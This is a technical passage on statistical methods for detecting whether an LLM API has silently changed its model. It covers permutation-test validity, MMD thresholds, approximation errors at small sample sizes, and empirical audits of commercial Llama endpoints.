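The corrected formula errs slightly in the other direction when the shuffles are drawn with replacement, because some shuffles may reproduce the true labeling. For a one-sided test with five outputs in each group and 100 shuffles, Phipson and Smyth find that the formula's smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. The two are nearly identical with larger samples. Phipson and Smyth provide software for the exact calculation.

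The auditor should fix B and the random seed before looking at the result. Suppose the p-value from all labelings would be 0.04. With 99 shuffles, the reported value would typically differ from this by about 0.02, so one run might raise an alarm and the next might not. With 9,999 shuffles, the typical error is 0.002. The guarantee holds for either number of shuffles, but not if the auditor tries one seed after another until one raises an alarm.

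### The smallest p-value a small sample can give

The number of labelings also limits how small p can be. With equal sample sizes, at least two labelings always tie for the largest distance, because swapping the labels of the two samples doesn't change the distance. The table gives the smallest p-value that a test using every labeling can produce.

| Outputs per side | Possible labelings | Smallest p |
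|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.00058 |

With three outputs per side, an auditor working at level 0.05 can never raise an alarm, however much the two models' outputs differ. A stricter level requires more outputs. For example, an auditor who tries five kernels with the Bonferroni correction tests each at 0.01, which requires at least five outputs per side.

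*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses an MMD permutation test on embeddings to compare sets of creative works, including human and AI-generated art. The paper reports that the test often detects a difference with 5 to 10 images or 7 to 20 texts per group. The table shows that samples of these sizes can reach significance at level 0.05, but that five images per group cannot reach level 0.001, however different the two sets are.

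If outputs from the current model are scarce but the reference model is available, the auditor can enlarge the reference sample. Ten reference outputs and three current ones can be labeled in 286 ways. Because the sample sizes differ, swapping the two labels doesn't give another valid labeling, so p can be as low as 1/286, or 0.0035. The test can then raise an alarm, but the larger reference sample doesn't make one likely, because three outputs still provide little information about the current model.

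With random shuffles, an audit can get around the limit by luck. With three outputs per side and 19 random shuffles, there is a 14% chance that no shuffle reproduces a perfect separation or its mirror image. The formula then gives p = 1/20 = 0.05, and the auditor raises an alarm. The guarantee still holds, because the false-alarm rate over all possible audits is below 5%. But another analyst who shuffled the same six outputs would probably not get the alarm. For samples this small, it is better to go through every labeling.

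Ties can push the actual false-alarm rate well below α. In the tool example, only a perfect separation of A from B gives p ≤ 0.05. If an unchanged agent chooses each tool half the time, this happens in 2 of 256 audits, so the false-alarm rate is 0.8% rather than 5%. In theory, the auditor can raise the rate to α by deciding borderline cases at random, a method that Hemerik and Goeman describe and that goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1952. In this example, the auditor would raise an alarm on AAAB against ABBB with probability 4.7%. Few auditors would want to defend an accusation that rested on a random draw, so they usually accept the lower false-alarm rate and the lower power that comes with it.

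### Shuffling within each prompt

The right way to shuffle depends on how the auditor chose the prompts. In Gao and colleagues' setup, each query uses a randomly drawn prompt, so the number of answers per prompt varies by chance in both samples. Each prompt and its answer form one observation. These pairs are i.i.d. under the null hypothesis, so the auditor can shuffle all of them together.

Many auditors instead send every prompt a fixed number of times. The pairs are then no longer exchangeable. If each model answers each prompt 10 times, the true labeling always gives 10 answers per side, while a shuffle of the whole pool might put 13 answers to one prompt on the reference side and 7 on the current side. With a kernel that is zero between prompts, this imbalance raises the MMD just as a difference between the models would, so the shuffled values and the threshold are too large.

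Shuffling answers across prompts can make the test miss a change that shuffling within each prompt would detect. Suppose an auditor sends 25 yes-or-no prompts ten times each to both models. The reference model always answers yes, but the current model answers no twice for every prompt, or 50 times in 250. With the exact-match kernel, the squared MMD is 0.0032. If the auditor shuffles all 500 answers together, the shuffled values average 0.0078 and almost all of them exceed 0.0032, so the test misses the change. If the auditor shuffles only among answers to the same prompt, the chance that a shuffled value reaches 0.0032 is about one in 130 million.

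Wang and colleagues shuffle in this second way, within each situation. For each of their 20 situations, they pool the 50 choices from each endpoint and randomly split the 100 choices into two groups of 50. They then combine the groups across situations and recompute the total distance. The earlier proof still works because, if the queries are independent, choices within one situation are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Within-prompt shuffling is the safer default because it also works when the prompts were drawn at random.

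Failed requests can leave one side with fewer answers to some prompts than the other. Shuffling the whole pool could then cause a false alarm, because the statistic picks up the difference in prompt counts. Shuffling within each prompt keeps the counts fixed, and the test stays valid as long as the failures did not depend on the content of the answers. Computing a separate distance for each prompt and adding them up also helps, because the unequal counts then contribute nothing to the total.

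If the kernel is zero between prompts, within-prompt shuffling needs at least two answers per prompt from each side. With one answer from each, a shuffle can only exchange the two, which leaves the distance at T₀, so p is always 1 regardless of the number of prompts. With two answers per side, the smallest possible p is 1/3 for one prompt, 1/9 for two and 1/27 for three. An auditor who prefers many prompts with one answer per side needs a kernel that also compares answers to different prompts, so that the test can detect a change common to many of them.

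### Steps that use the labels

In the proof, the statistic includes every step from the raw outputs to the final number. A step that ignores the labels gives the same result in every shuffle, so the auditor can do it once, but any step that uses the labels must be repeated after each shuffle. Otherwise the true labeling is handled differently from the shuffled ones, and T₀ is no longer equally likely to take any rank.

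The most common setting computed from the data is the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel. If the auditor uses the median distance over the pooled sample, one computation is enough, because shuffling the labels does not change the pool. If the auditor uses the median distance within the reference sample, or scales each feature by its standard deviation there, these values must be recomputed for each shuffled reference group. Using the pool for both is usually simpler.

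Choosing the bandwidth from the data is harder to justify in tests with large-sample thresholds. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) uses the median rule in all its experiments because the rule performs well, but states that neither its own theory nor most earlier guarantees cover a bandwidth chosen this way. A permutation test with the pooled median needs no extra theory, because the choice of bandwidth is part of the statistic.

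Choosing the kernel that gives the largest distance uses the labels. To keep the test valid, the auditor must repeat the choice in every shuffle, so that each shuffled value is also the largest over all the kernels. A classifier or a learned kernel would need retraining each time. With 999 shuffles, that means 1,000 training runs, including the one on the original labels, so most researchers train on separate data.

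Data cleaning can also depend on the labels. Applying one rule to the whole pool preserves the symmetry, but removing duplicates or truncated answers from the current sample alone would break it. Chauvin and colleagues treat missing log-probabilities symmetrically. An API returns probabilities for only a few top tokens, so a token may appear in one response and not in another. They list every token that appears in either sample, and if a response lacks one of them, they fill the gap with the lowest value in that response. Neither step depends on which sample the response came from.

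### Saving computing time

For a small audit, the shuffles take almost no computing time. Sixty pooled outputs have 1,770 distinct pairs. The auditor computes the similarity of each pair only once, even with a slow kernel such as all-substrings, and stores the result. Each shuffle then only regroups and sums the stored values.

Storage and time become a problem with many thousands of outputs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025), in *Cheap Permutation Testing*, divide the outputs into bins of equal size and shuffle the bins instead of the individual outputs. The test stores only the total similarity between each pair of bins, so the time each shuffle takes depends on the number of bins, not the sample size. The full test takes about as long as computing the statistic once. It keeps the exact limit on false alarms because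 whole bins are also exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey also prove that its power is close to that of the ordinary test.

Small audits should not use bins, because binning reduces the number of possible labelings. Sixty outputs grouped into six bins of ten have only 20 labelings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, the same as with three unbinned outputs per side.

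In *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for the statistic itself by comparing every output only with a limited number of outputs chosen as landmarks. They draw the landmarks from the pooled samples, which makes the choice independent of the labels and lets them prove that the false-alarm rate stays at or below α. An earlier version of the approximation, which drew landmarks from the two samples separately, performed about as well in practice. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, the smallest MMD the test can reliably detect shrinks with sample size at the best rate any test can achieve.

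Other methods reduce the number of shuffles. Sequential tests stop shuffling once the outcome is clear, and an auditor can combine them with bins. An auditor can also run a few shuffles, fit a smooth curve to the results and read the p-value from the curve. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues warn that every such approximation they reviewed loses the guarantee at finite sample sizes. With thirty outputs per side, the approximation would save a few seconds at most.

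## Why large-sample thresholds mislead in small audits

An auditor can calculate the alarm threshold from a formula instead of shuffling labels. Most such formulas describe how the statistic behaves as the samples grow without limit, so they aren't guaranteed to hold for 30 outputs. Chatalic and colleagues warn that the resulting tests may perform poorly in finite samples. The actual errors range from negligible to severe, depending on the data and even more on the level α.

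### Why the MMD has no standard threshold

By the central limit theorem, the difference between two average answer lengths is approximately normal in large samples, so an auditor can use the same table of the normal distribution for every audit. The squared MMD is the squared distance between two average feature vectors. If the model has not changed, the true distance is zero and the difference between the vectors varies around zero, so squaring it produces a skewed distribution. If the model has changed, the difference varies around some other value, and the squared distance is approximately normal in large samples. Liu and colleagues can therefore use a normal distribution in their power formula, but the threshold cannot come from one because it is set for the case where the model has not changed.

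When the model has not changed, the kernel statistic is degenerate. This means that any pair of one reference output and one current output contributes zero to the statistic when averaged over all the other outputs the model could have produced. The variation from individual outputs, which normally dominates an average, therefore cancels, and only the variation from combinations of outputs remains.

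Gretton and colleagues derive the limit. For two samples of m outputs each, the distribution of m times the biased estimate of MMD² approaches that of

2(λ₁Z₁² + λ₂Z₂² + λ₃Z₃² + …)

where the Z's are independent standard normal variables. The square of each Z has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The weights λ are the variances of the features along their principal directions, so they depend on the kernel and on the distribution of the outputs, which the auditor does not know.

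With two tools and the exact-match kernel, the only weight is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent chooses tool A. The large-sample threshold for MMD² at level 0.05 is then 3.84 × 4p(1 − p)/m. This is 3.84/m if the agent chooses each tool half the time, and 1.38/m if it chooses A 10% of the time. An auditor who used 1.38/m for an agent that chooses each tool half the time would have a false-alarm rate of 24%, however large the samples. Text outputs can have hundreds of weights, all unknown.

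### Gamma, spectral and bootstrap approximations

Fitting a standard curve to the null distribution avoids the need to know the weights. The gamma approximation estimates the statistic's mean and variance under the null hypothesis, then takes the threshold from the gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. Pearson curves also match the skewness. Both methods are quick, but neither is guaranteed to give the right threshold, even with unlimited data.

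Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues instead estimate the weights in *A Fast, Consistent Kernel Two-Sample Test*. Their spectral method computes the similarities between all pooled outputs, centers them, and uses the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix as estimates of λ₁, λ₂ and so on. They then simulate the weighted sum to get a threshold. They prove that this threshold converges to the correct one as the sample grows, if the true weights shrink quickly enough.

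With two tools, the spectral method amounts to estimating the probability of choosing tool A from the pooled choices. Suppose the auditor records four choices before and four now, and the unchanged agent chooses each tool half the time. At level 0.05, the spectral method's false-alarm rate is then 7.0%, compared with 0.8% for the permutation test. If the agent chooses A only 10% of the time, the spectral method's rate drops to 0.5%. When an audit finds that the agent chose A four times before and once now, the spectral method raises an alarm, but the permutation test does not, because its p-value is 0.14.

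Larger samples can give much better results. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues tested these methods on gene-activity data and brain recordings, drawing both samples from one pool so that the null hypothesis was true. The table shows how often each method, run at level 0.05, raised a false alarm in 1,000 repetitions.

| Data | Points per side | Dimensions | Gamma | Pearson | Spectral | Permutation |
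|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor and normal tissue | 25 | 12,600 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| Cancer subtypes | 25 | 2,118 | 5% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| Brain recordings I | 500 | 63 | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Brain recordings II | 500 | 100 | 4% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

With 1,000 repetitions, the observed rate would typically fall within about 0.7 percentage points of a true rate of 5%, so the 6% for permutation may be chance. None of the approximations clearly exceeded the level, even with 25 points in thousands of dimensions. The spectral method rejected too rarely on the tissue data. These results are reassuring for an auditor who runs one test at level 0.05, though they come from four datasets and one kernel, the Gaussian with the median rule.

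In the same paper, the tests had more trouble with text. They had to distinguish five-line extracts from Canadian parliamentary debates on different topics, such as fisheries and immigration. Every test detected the difference every time with more than 30 extracts per side, but with fewer than 30, the spectral method missed it far more often than the others did. Under both text kernels, each extract was much more similar to itself than to any other, so small samples gave a distorted estimate of the weights. With a kernel that counts shared substrings, the permutation, gamma and Pearson tests could tell the topics apart with just ten extracts per side.

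The bootstrap also resamples the pooled outputs, but it draws them with replacement, so the same output can appear several times. This treats the pool as the model's true distribution. (What Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues call "bootstrap" draws without replacement, so the table lists it as permutation.) If the agent chose A four times before and B four times now, the bootstrap p-value is 2/256, or 0.008, while the permutation p-value is 0.029. The two p-values converge as the samples grow, but the proof of the false-alarm limit covers only the permutation test. The same caveat applies to the multiplier bootstrap, which saves time by attaching random weights to the outputs instead of redrawing them. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023) use it to set the threshold for a test that combines several kernels.

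### Cross-MMD

Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, change the statistic so that its limit is a normal distribution. Their cross-MMD test works as follows:

1. Split each sample into two halves.
2. Use the second halves to estimate the witness function, which gives high scores to reference-like outputs.
3. Apply this function to the first halves, and subtract the average score of the current outputs from that of the reference outputs.
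4. Divide the difference by its estimated standard error, and raise an alarm at level 0.05 if the result is at least 1.645.

Once the second half of each sample has fixed the scoring function, the scores of the first-half outputs are independent, and the test compares two ordinary averages. The central limit theorem applies again, so the threshold is 1.645 for every kernel and every distribution that meets mild conditions.

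Splitting the data reduces cross-MMD's power. Shekhar and colleagues estimate the loss at a factor of about √2, based on formulas for simpler problems with normally distributed data. If the permutation test has 80% power, their rule predicts about 55% for cross-MMD. In those simpler problems, cross-MMD would need about 41% more outputs to make up the loss. The rule closely matched the simulated power of the permutation test when one of two normal distributions had a shifted mean. Cross-MMD computes its statistic once instead of hundreds of times, but this matters only for large samples.

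The evidence on false alarms is favorable but limited. In simulations, the statistic looked close to normal with 10 and with 500 dimensions, with equal and unequal sample sizes, and with two kernels. The distribution of the ordinary MMD, divided by its standard deviation, changed considerably across the same settings. Shekhar and colleagues also ran a formal normality test on 200 simulated values at each sample size and found no departure from normality. However, only about ten of 200 values should fall beyond the 5% threshold, so the test is a weak check on the part of the distribution that produces alarms. Two faster kernel tests they ran for comparison controlled false alarms poorly when the number of dimensions was large relative to the sample size.

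Song points out that a statistic can have the same limiting distribution for all data without giving a valid test at any finite sample size. For example, suppose the two-tool agent still chooses each tool half the time and the auditor records eight choices per side. Summing the probabilities of all outcomes that trigger cross-MMD gives a false-alarm rate of 6.0% at level 0.05. Most auditors would tolerate that small excess, but the problem is much worse at stricter levels.

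### Strict levels and the far tail

With the Bonferroni correction, an auditor who checks 1,000 endpoints at an overall level of 0.05 tests each at 0.00005. The threshold then lies far out in the tail of the null distribution, where approximations are least reliable.

Theorems on the accuracy of normal approximations often limit the absolute error in a probability. If that error is at most one percentage point, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of at most 6%, which is usually acceptable. But a test with a nominal rate of 0.005% could have an actual rate of about 1%, which is about 200 times the nominal rate. A typical bound of this kind halves only when the sample size quadruples.

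Treating the ordinary MMD as normal can produce too many false alarms even with very large samples. In the two-tool case, a normal threshold with the correct mean and variance gives a false-alarm rate of 6.8% at level 0.05 and about 2% at level 0.001, which is twenty times too high. More data does not fix this, because the MMD's limiting distribution is not normal. The gamma and Pearson approximations come closer, but they can also fail in large samples. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues tested both with 5,000 points per side from a distribution with two peaks, and found them less accurate than the spectral method at almost every bandwidth, with the widest gap in the upper tail.

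Cross-MMD has the right large-sample limit, but eight choices per side are too few to reach it. At level 0.001, its false-alarm rate in the two-tool example is 2.6%. Sometimes the first half of the reference sample contains only one tool and the first half of the current sample contains only the other. The scores then do not vary within either group, so the estimated standard error is zero and the statistic is infinite. This causes a false alarm in 0.28% of audits, however strict the threshold. An auditor who used this test on 1,000 unchanged endpoints, at level 0.00005 each, would have a 94% chance of at least one false alarm instead of the intended 5%.

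A permutation test can't raise an alarm at that level with eight outputs per side. It needs at least nine, which make its smallest possible p-value 2/48,620, or about 0.00004. If the auditor shuffles the labels at random instead of going through every labeling, the test also needs at least 19,999 shuffles. Too little data therefore prevents a permutation test from raising an alarm, but it can cause an approximate test to raise one.

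### Thresholds that hold at any sample size

Some formulas do guarantee the false-alarm rate for small samples. They come from concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average of independent observations can stray from its expected value, whatever the distribution. For a kernel with values between 0 and K and two samples of m outputs, Gretton and colleagues prove that a test has level α if it raises an alarm only when the biased estimate of the MMD (the square root of the estimate used so far) reaches

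√(2K/m) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α)))

With K = 1 and α = 0.05, this is √(2/m) × 3.45.

The largest possible MMD with such a kernel is √2, which occurs when outputs have similarity 1 within each sample and 0 between samples, so that MMD² = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The threshold exceeds √2 whenever m is below 12, so a test with 11 or fewer outputs per side can never raise an alarm, even if the old model always answered "yes" and the new one always answers "no". A permutation test can detect that change with four outputs per side. Gretton and colleagues give a second bound, for the unbiased estimate, which also can signal a change only with at least 12 outputs per side and decreases more slowly as the samples grow.

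Bounds for unequal samples can be even stricter. In *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026) derive one while studying which sensors are responsible for a change in a time series. For a kernel between 0 and 1, their MMD threshold is (4 + 2√ln(2/α))/√s, where s is the size of the smaller sample. At level 0.05, the test cannot raise an alarm unless both samples contain at least 31 outputs, so enlarging the reference sample does not help if only 30 current outputs are available.

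The table compares these bounds with the large-sample threshold for an agent that chooses each of two tools half the time. All values are for MMD² at level 0.05, and the test cannot raise an alarm where the threshold exceeds 2.

| Outputs per side | Large-sample threshold | Gretton and colleagues | Ouerfelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 5.94 | 15.4 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 1.98 | 5.12 |
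| 30 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 250 | 0.015 | 0.095 | 0.25 |

With 30 choices per side, the number of A's in the two samples must differ by at least 8 to cross the large-sample threshold, and by at least 19 to cross the bound from Gretton and colleagues. In large samples, the bound's actual false-alarm rate for this agent is about one in a million, although the auditor was willing to accept one in twenty.

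The bounds are conservative because they must hold for the worst possible distribution and don't use the outputs the auditor has collected. Gretton and colleagues acknowledge this and say thresholds based on the limiting distribution work better in practice. Ouerfelli and colleagues use permutation with 1,000 shuffles in their experiments. Giacofci and colleagues also choose permutation over the spectral and gamma approximations, for its finite-sample guarantee.

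### Normal error bars in AI evaluation

Evaluations that report a single score face a similar problem. Evaluators often draw error bars on a benchmark score by taking the share of correct answers, plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it is appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small, specialized ones, where they find that the error bars are usually far too narrow.

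Error bars that are too narrow cause false alarms in a drift audit. Suppose the auditor knows that the audited model answers 90% of one type of question correctly, and raises an alarm if the 95% interval for the current model excludes 90%. If the model has not changed, the false-alarm rate should be 5%. With ten questions it is 35%, mainly because the model often answers all ten correctly. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. The false-alarm rate is 19% with 30 questions, 7% with 100 and 6% with 300.

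For this model, the error is already small at a few hundred questions, far fewer than the thousands that Bowyer and colleagues mention. But the number of questions is a poor guide to the error when one outcome is rare. If the model answers 99% of questions correctly, the false-alarm rate with 300 questions is still about 20%, because the interval depends on only about three wrong answers. An auditor who tracks rare refusals or rare unsafe answers will often have this problem.

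Bowyer and colleagues recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods and provide a Python library for the Bayesian ones. An auditor who knows the old rate can also avoid the problem by adding up exact binomial probabilities, as in the earlier refusal example.

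## What the test detects, and at what cost in queries

An auditor with a valid threshold can limit false alarms but still not know how often the test will detect a real change. Gao and colleagues measured this by altering language models in known ways and counting how often an MMD test detected the change. They then ran the test on commercial endpoints. Newer detectors use far fewer tokens, but some need access that many providers don't offer, and some have relied in practice on thresholds with no proven false-alarm rate.

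### Power in simulation

Each simulated audit used 25 prompts, each a request to continue a short Wikipedia extract in one of five languages. Answers were limited to 50 tokens. The audit compared 250 answers from the original model with 250 from an altered copy, an average of ten per prompt from each model, at a significance level of 0.05. Gao and colleagues ran 100 audits for each comparison and repeated them with ten sets of prompts.

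Some of the copies stored each parameter in 4, 8 or 16 bits instead of 32. Others carried a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a platform recognize its own text. The Hamming kernel, which compares answers position by position, had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations. The table gives its power for eight models, and the last column shows how often it raised an alarm when nothing had changed.

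| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermark | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 47% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 75% | 6% |

Power varied widely around the median. The test almost always detected 4-bit compression in the Llama models, but only 12% of the time in Gemma 2 9B. Low power may mean that the compressed copy behaves almost exactly like the original, so a miss does little harm, or that the copy differs in ways the kernel doesn't capture. The second explanation seems to be true of the 16-bit copies. The test had much lower power against them, and power rose only slowly with sample size, while tests that compare whole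 answers could detect them every time with enough data.

These figures use thresholds from fresh reference samples, not from permutation, so an auditor who shuffles labels should treat them as approximate.

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. In one comparison, the test's power to detect 8-bit compression was 11% with English extracts, 27% with German ones and 100% with French or Spanish ones. A mixture of all five languages gave 79%, but a mixture of Wikipedia extracts and chatbot questions gave only 10%. An auditor can't easily predict which prompts will be sensitive, so a pass on one type of prompt is weak evidence about the others.

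Power also drops when the API returns only text and the auditor has to compare characters instead of tokens. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 93% to 38% against the 4-bit copy, and from 79% to 30% against the 8-bit copy. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from 10 to 50 raised power to 100% and 96%, respectively, and Gao and colleagues estimate that this larger audit would cost less than $5. Enlarging only the reference sample helped slightly, so the auditor has to pay for more answers from the provider.

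The test could also detect fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test distinguished it from the original more than 50% of the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia extracts. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 triggered an alarm at least 97% of the time.

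Replacing the whole model was usually the easiest change to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap 100% of the time except those within the Llama family. Customers might worry most about a provider advertising Llama 3.1 70B but serving the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the test's power for that swap was only 53%. For the reverse swap, it was 75%. A permutation test with equal sample sizes treats the two samples symmetrically, so its power would be the same in both directions if the prompts were the same.

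### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. They used the Wikipedia task at every endpoint and added coding tasks and chatbot questions for the 8B models. At the most expensive endpoint, one test cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the task. At the cheapest, all three tests together cost less than $0.02.

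Running a model at 16 bits was common practice, so the audit accepted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version as honest. It compared each endpoint with both versions and rejected the endpoint only if both p-values were below α. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α without correcting for two tests. An honest provider serves one of the two versions, and a false alarm requires the test against that version to reject, which happens with probability at most α. The rule reduces power, because an altered model has to differ detectably from both versions.

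To make the verdicts less dependent on one sample, Gao and colleagues repeated the test on ten samples at level 0.01 and failed an endpoint if the average rejection rate was at least 0.5. They did not prove a bound on this rule's false-alarm rate, but Markov's inequality gives one. If each test rejects an honest endpoint with probability at most 0.01, the expected value of the average rejection rate is also at most 0.01. Because that average is never negative, the probability that it reaches 0.5 and the honest endpoint fails is at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

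The probability would be about one in 40 million if the ten tests were independent, but they all drew their samples with replacement from one stock of up to 250 answers per prompt. If that stock was unusual, all ten would tend to make the same mistake. Markov's inequality holds however strongly the tests depend on one another, provided that each test's false rejection rate does not exceed its level. In a control run, the procedure rejected the genuine 32-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B 6% of the time, which would raise the bound for that model to 12%. The control rate for the other three models was 0%.

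Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. If every endpoint had matched its reference model and every test had kept its false positive rate to 1% or less, the expected number of failures would have been at most 0.62, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall result. But some individual verdicts were close. Amazon's version of Llama 3 70B failed with a rejection rate of 58%, while Replicate's passed with 48%. A rate of 48% is still strong evidence of a difference, because an endpoint that matches its reference model should average 1% or less.

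A provider could also pass the test while serving an altered model. When Gao and colleagues applied the full procedure to two altered copies of Llama 3 8B, it never rejected the 8-bit copy and rejected the watermarked copy 12% of the time.

A model could fail the test without giving worse answers. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B failed but solved 68% of the coding tasks, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. Perplexity's version solved 6%. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B gave unusually similar answers to the same prompt. A lower temperature could explain this, but the test can't identify the cause.

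These results don't show what any of the companies serve today, and Anyscale closed its endpoints while the study was still collecting data. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

### Ranking answers with the reference model

An auditor who can run the published weights can also read the probabilities the model assigns to each token. The MMD test ignores this information. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use it as follows:

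1. Send 100 different prompts to the API, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the local reference model.
3. Score every answer. For each of its tokens, find the token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then average the logarithms of the ranks.
4. Calculate the API answer's percentile among the reference scores for the same prompt, breaking ties at random.
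5. Test whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the reference model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 answers to a prompt, because all 101 are exchangeable. The percentiles should then be uniform. The last step sorts them from r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎ and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

which grows as the percentiles depart from even spacing.

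The published formula divides the rank by the number of reference answers, so the percentiles are only approximately uniform. An auditor can make them exactly uniform by counting the API's own answer too. The percentile is then (b + U(1 + t))/(m + 1), where b is the number of reference scores below the API's score, t is the number tied with it, m is the number of reference answers, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. With these percentiles, the test is finite-sample valid if the answers to different prompts are independent and the auditor takes the threshold from the exact distribution of ω² for n uniform values.

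The method sends each prompt only once, so the auditor can use ordinary user questions, which a dishonest provider would struggle to recognize as a test. But it works only for open-weight models. It also pools percentiles from different prompts, so a change that raised the scores on half the prompts and lowered them on the rest could leave the pooled percentiles uniform and go undetected.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with an MMD test that used ten prompts and ten answers per prompt, so both used 100 API queries. They varied the share of queries that a dishonest provider passed to an altered model and averaged the power over all shares from 0 to 100%. When the altered model was a 4-bit copy, the rank test averaged 0.39 and MMD 0.21 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.59 and 0.50 for Mistral 7B, and 0.64 and 0.63 for Llama 3.2 3B. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral.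 When the provider added a hidden instruction meant to disable the model's safeguards, the rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 and MMD 0.75 to 0.82.

The comparison is fair in API fees but not in data, because the rank test used 10,000 reference answers and their token probabilities, while the MMD test used only the text of far fewer reference answers.

### Detectors that need only a few tokens

Most of the cost of an MMD audit comes from long answers. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) introduced log-probability tracking, which needs only one token per answer. The auditor sends the prompt "x" and records the log probabilities that the API reports for the most likely first tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the server batches each request with other users', so the auditor averages them over several requests and measures how far the averages have moved. This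 method can detect a change in the probability of a token that the model would almost never output.

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on TinyChange, a benchmark they built that makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, removing parameters or adding random noise to them. Across five models, log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen altered sample higher than an unaltered one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

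A simpler method, which compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, had an AUC of 0.878. Its confidence interval overlapped heavily with that of log-probability tracking, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over this method is its lower cost.

At the prices in the study, hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $146 with MMD. These sums pay for one request per prompt each hour, so collecting ten new answers per prompt for a test would take ten hours. Running such a test every hour would cost about ten times as much with either method. The price difference matters less for occasional checks, since a weekly MMD test against a stored reference sample would cost less than $10 a year.

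The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider can also refuse requests for such short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

The method's permutation test keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level if the requests are exchangeable, but the field study used a different rule. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They reported a change when the difference between two adjacent 24-hour windows was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

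Without assumptions about the distribution, a threshold of twelve standard deviations guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 145 per check, and the study made roughly 375,000 checks. The true rate is probably much lower, but the providers did not help establish it. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details of earlier suspected changes, though Nebius said it changes its systems regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

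Border Input tracking, or B3IT, achieves similar sensitivity without log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by d and the temperature is τ, it chooses the higher-scoring one with probability

1/(1 + exp(−d/τ))

when no other token is competitive. With an exact tie, this is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small change in the model then raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability becomes 50.2%, and detecting the shift would take hundreds of thousands of answers. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough. If d had been 1 to begin with, the model would have chosen the same token before and after, and the change would have been invisible at low temperature.

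To find these border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps the prompts whose first output token varies. Among 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. The auditor stores 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later collects three new answers to each. On an extended version of TinyChange, this method had an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. An MMD test at temperature 0 cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88.

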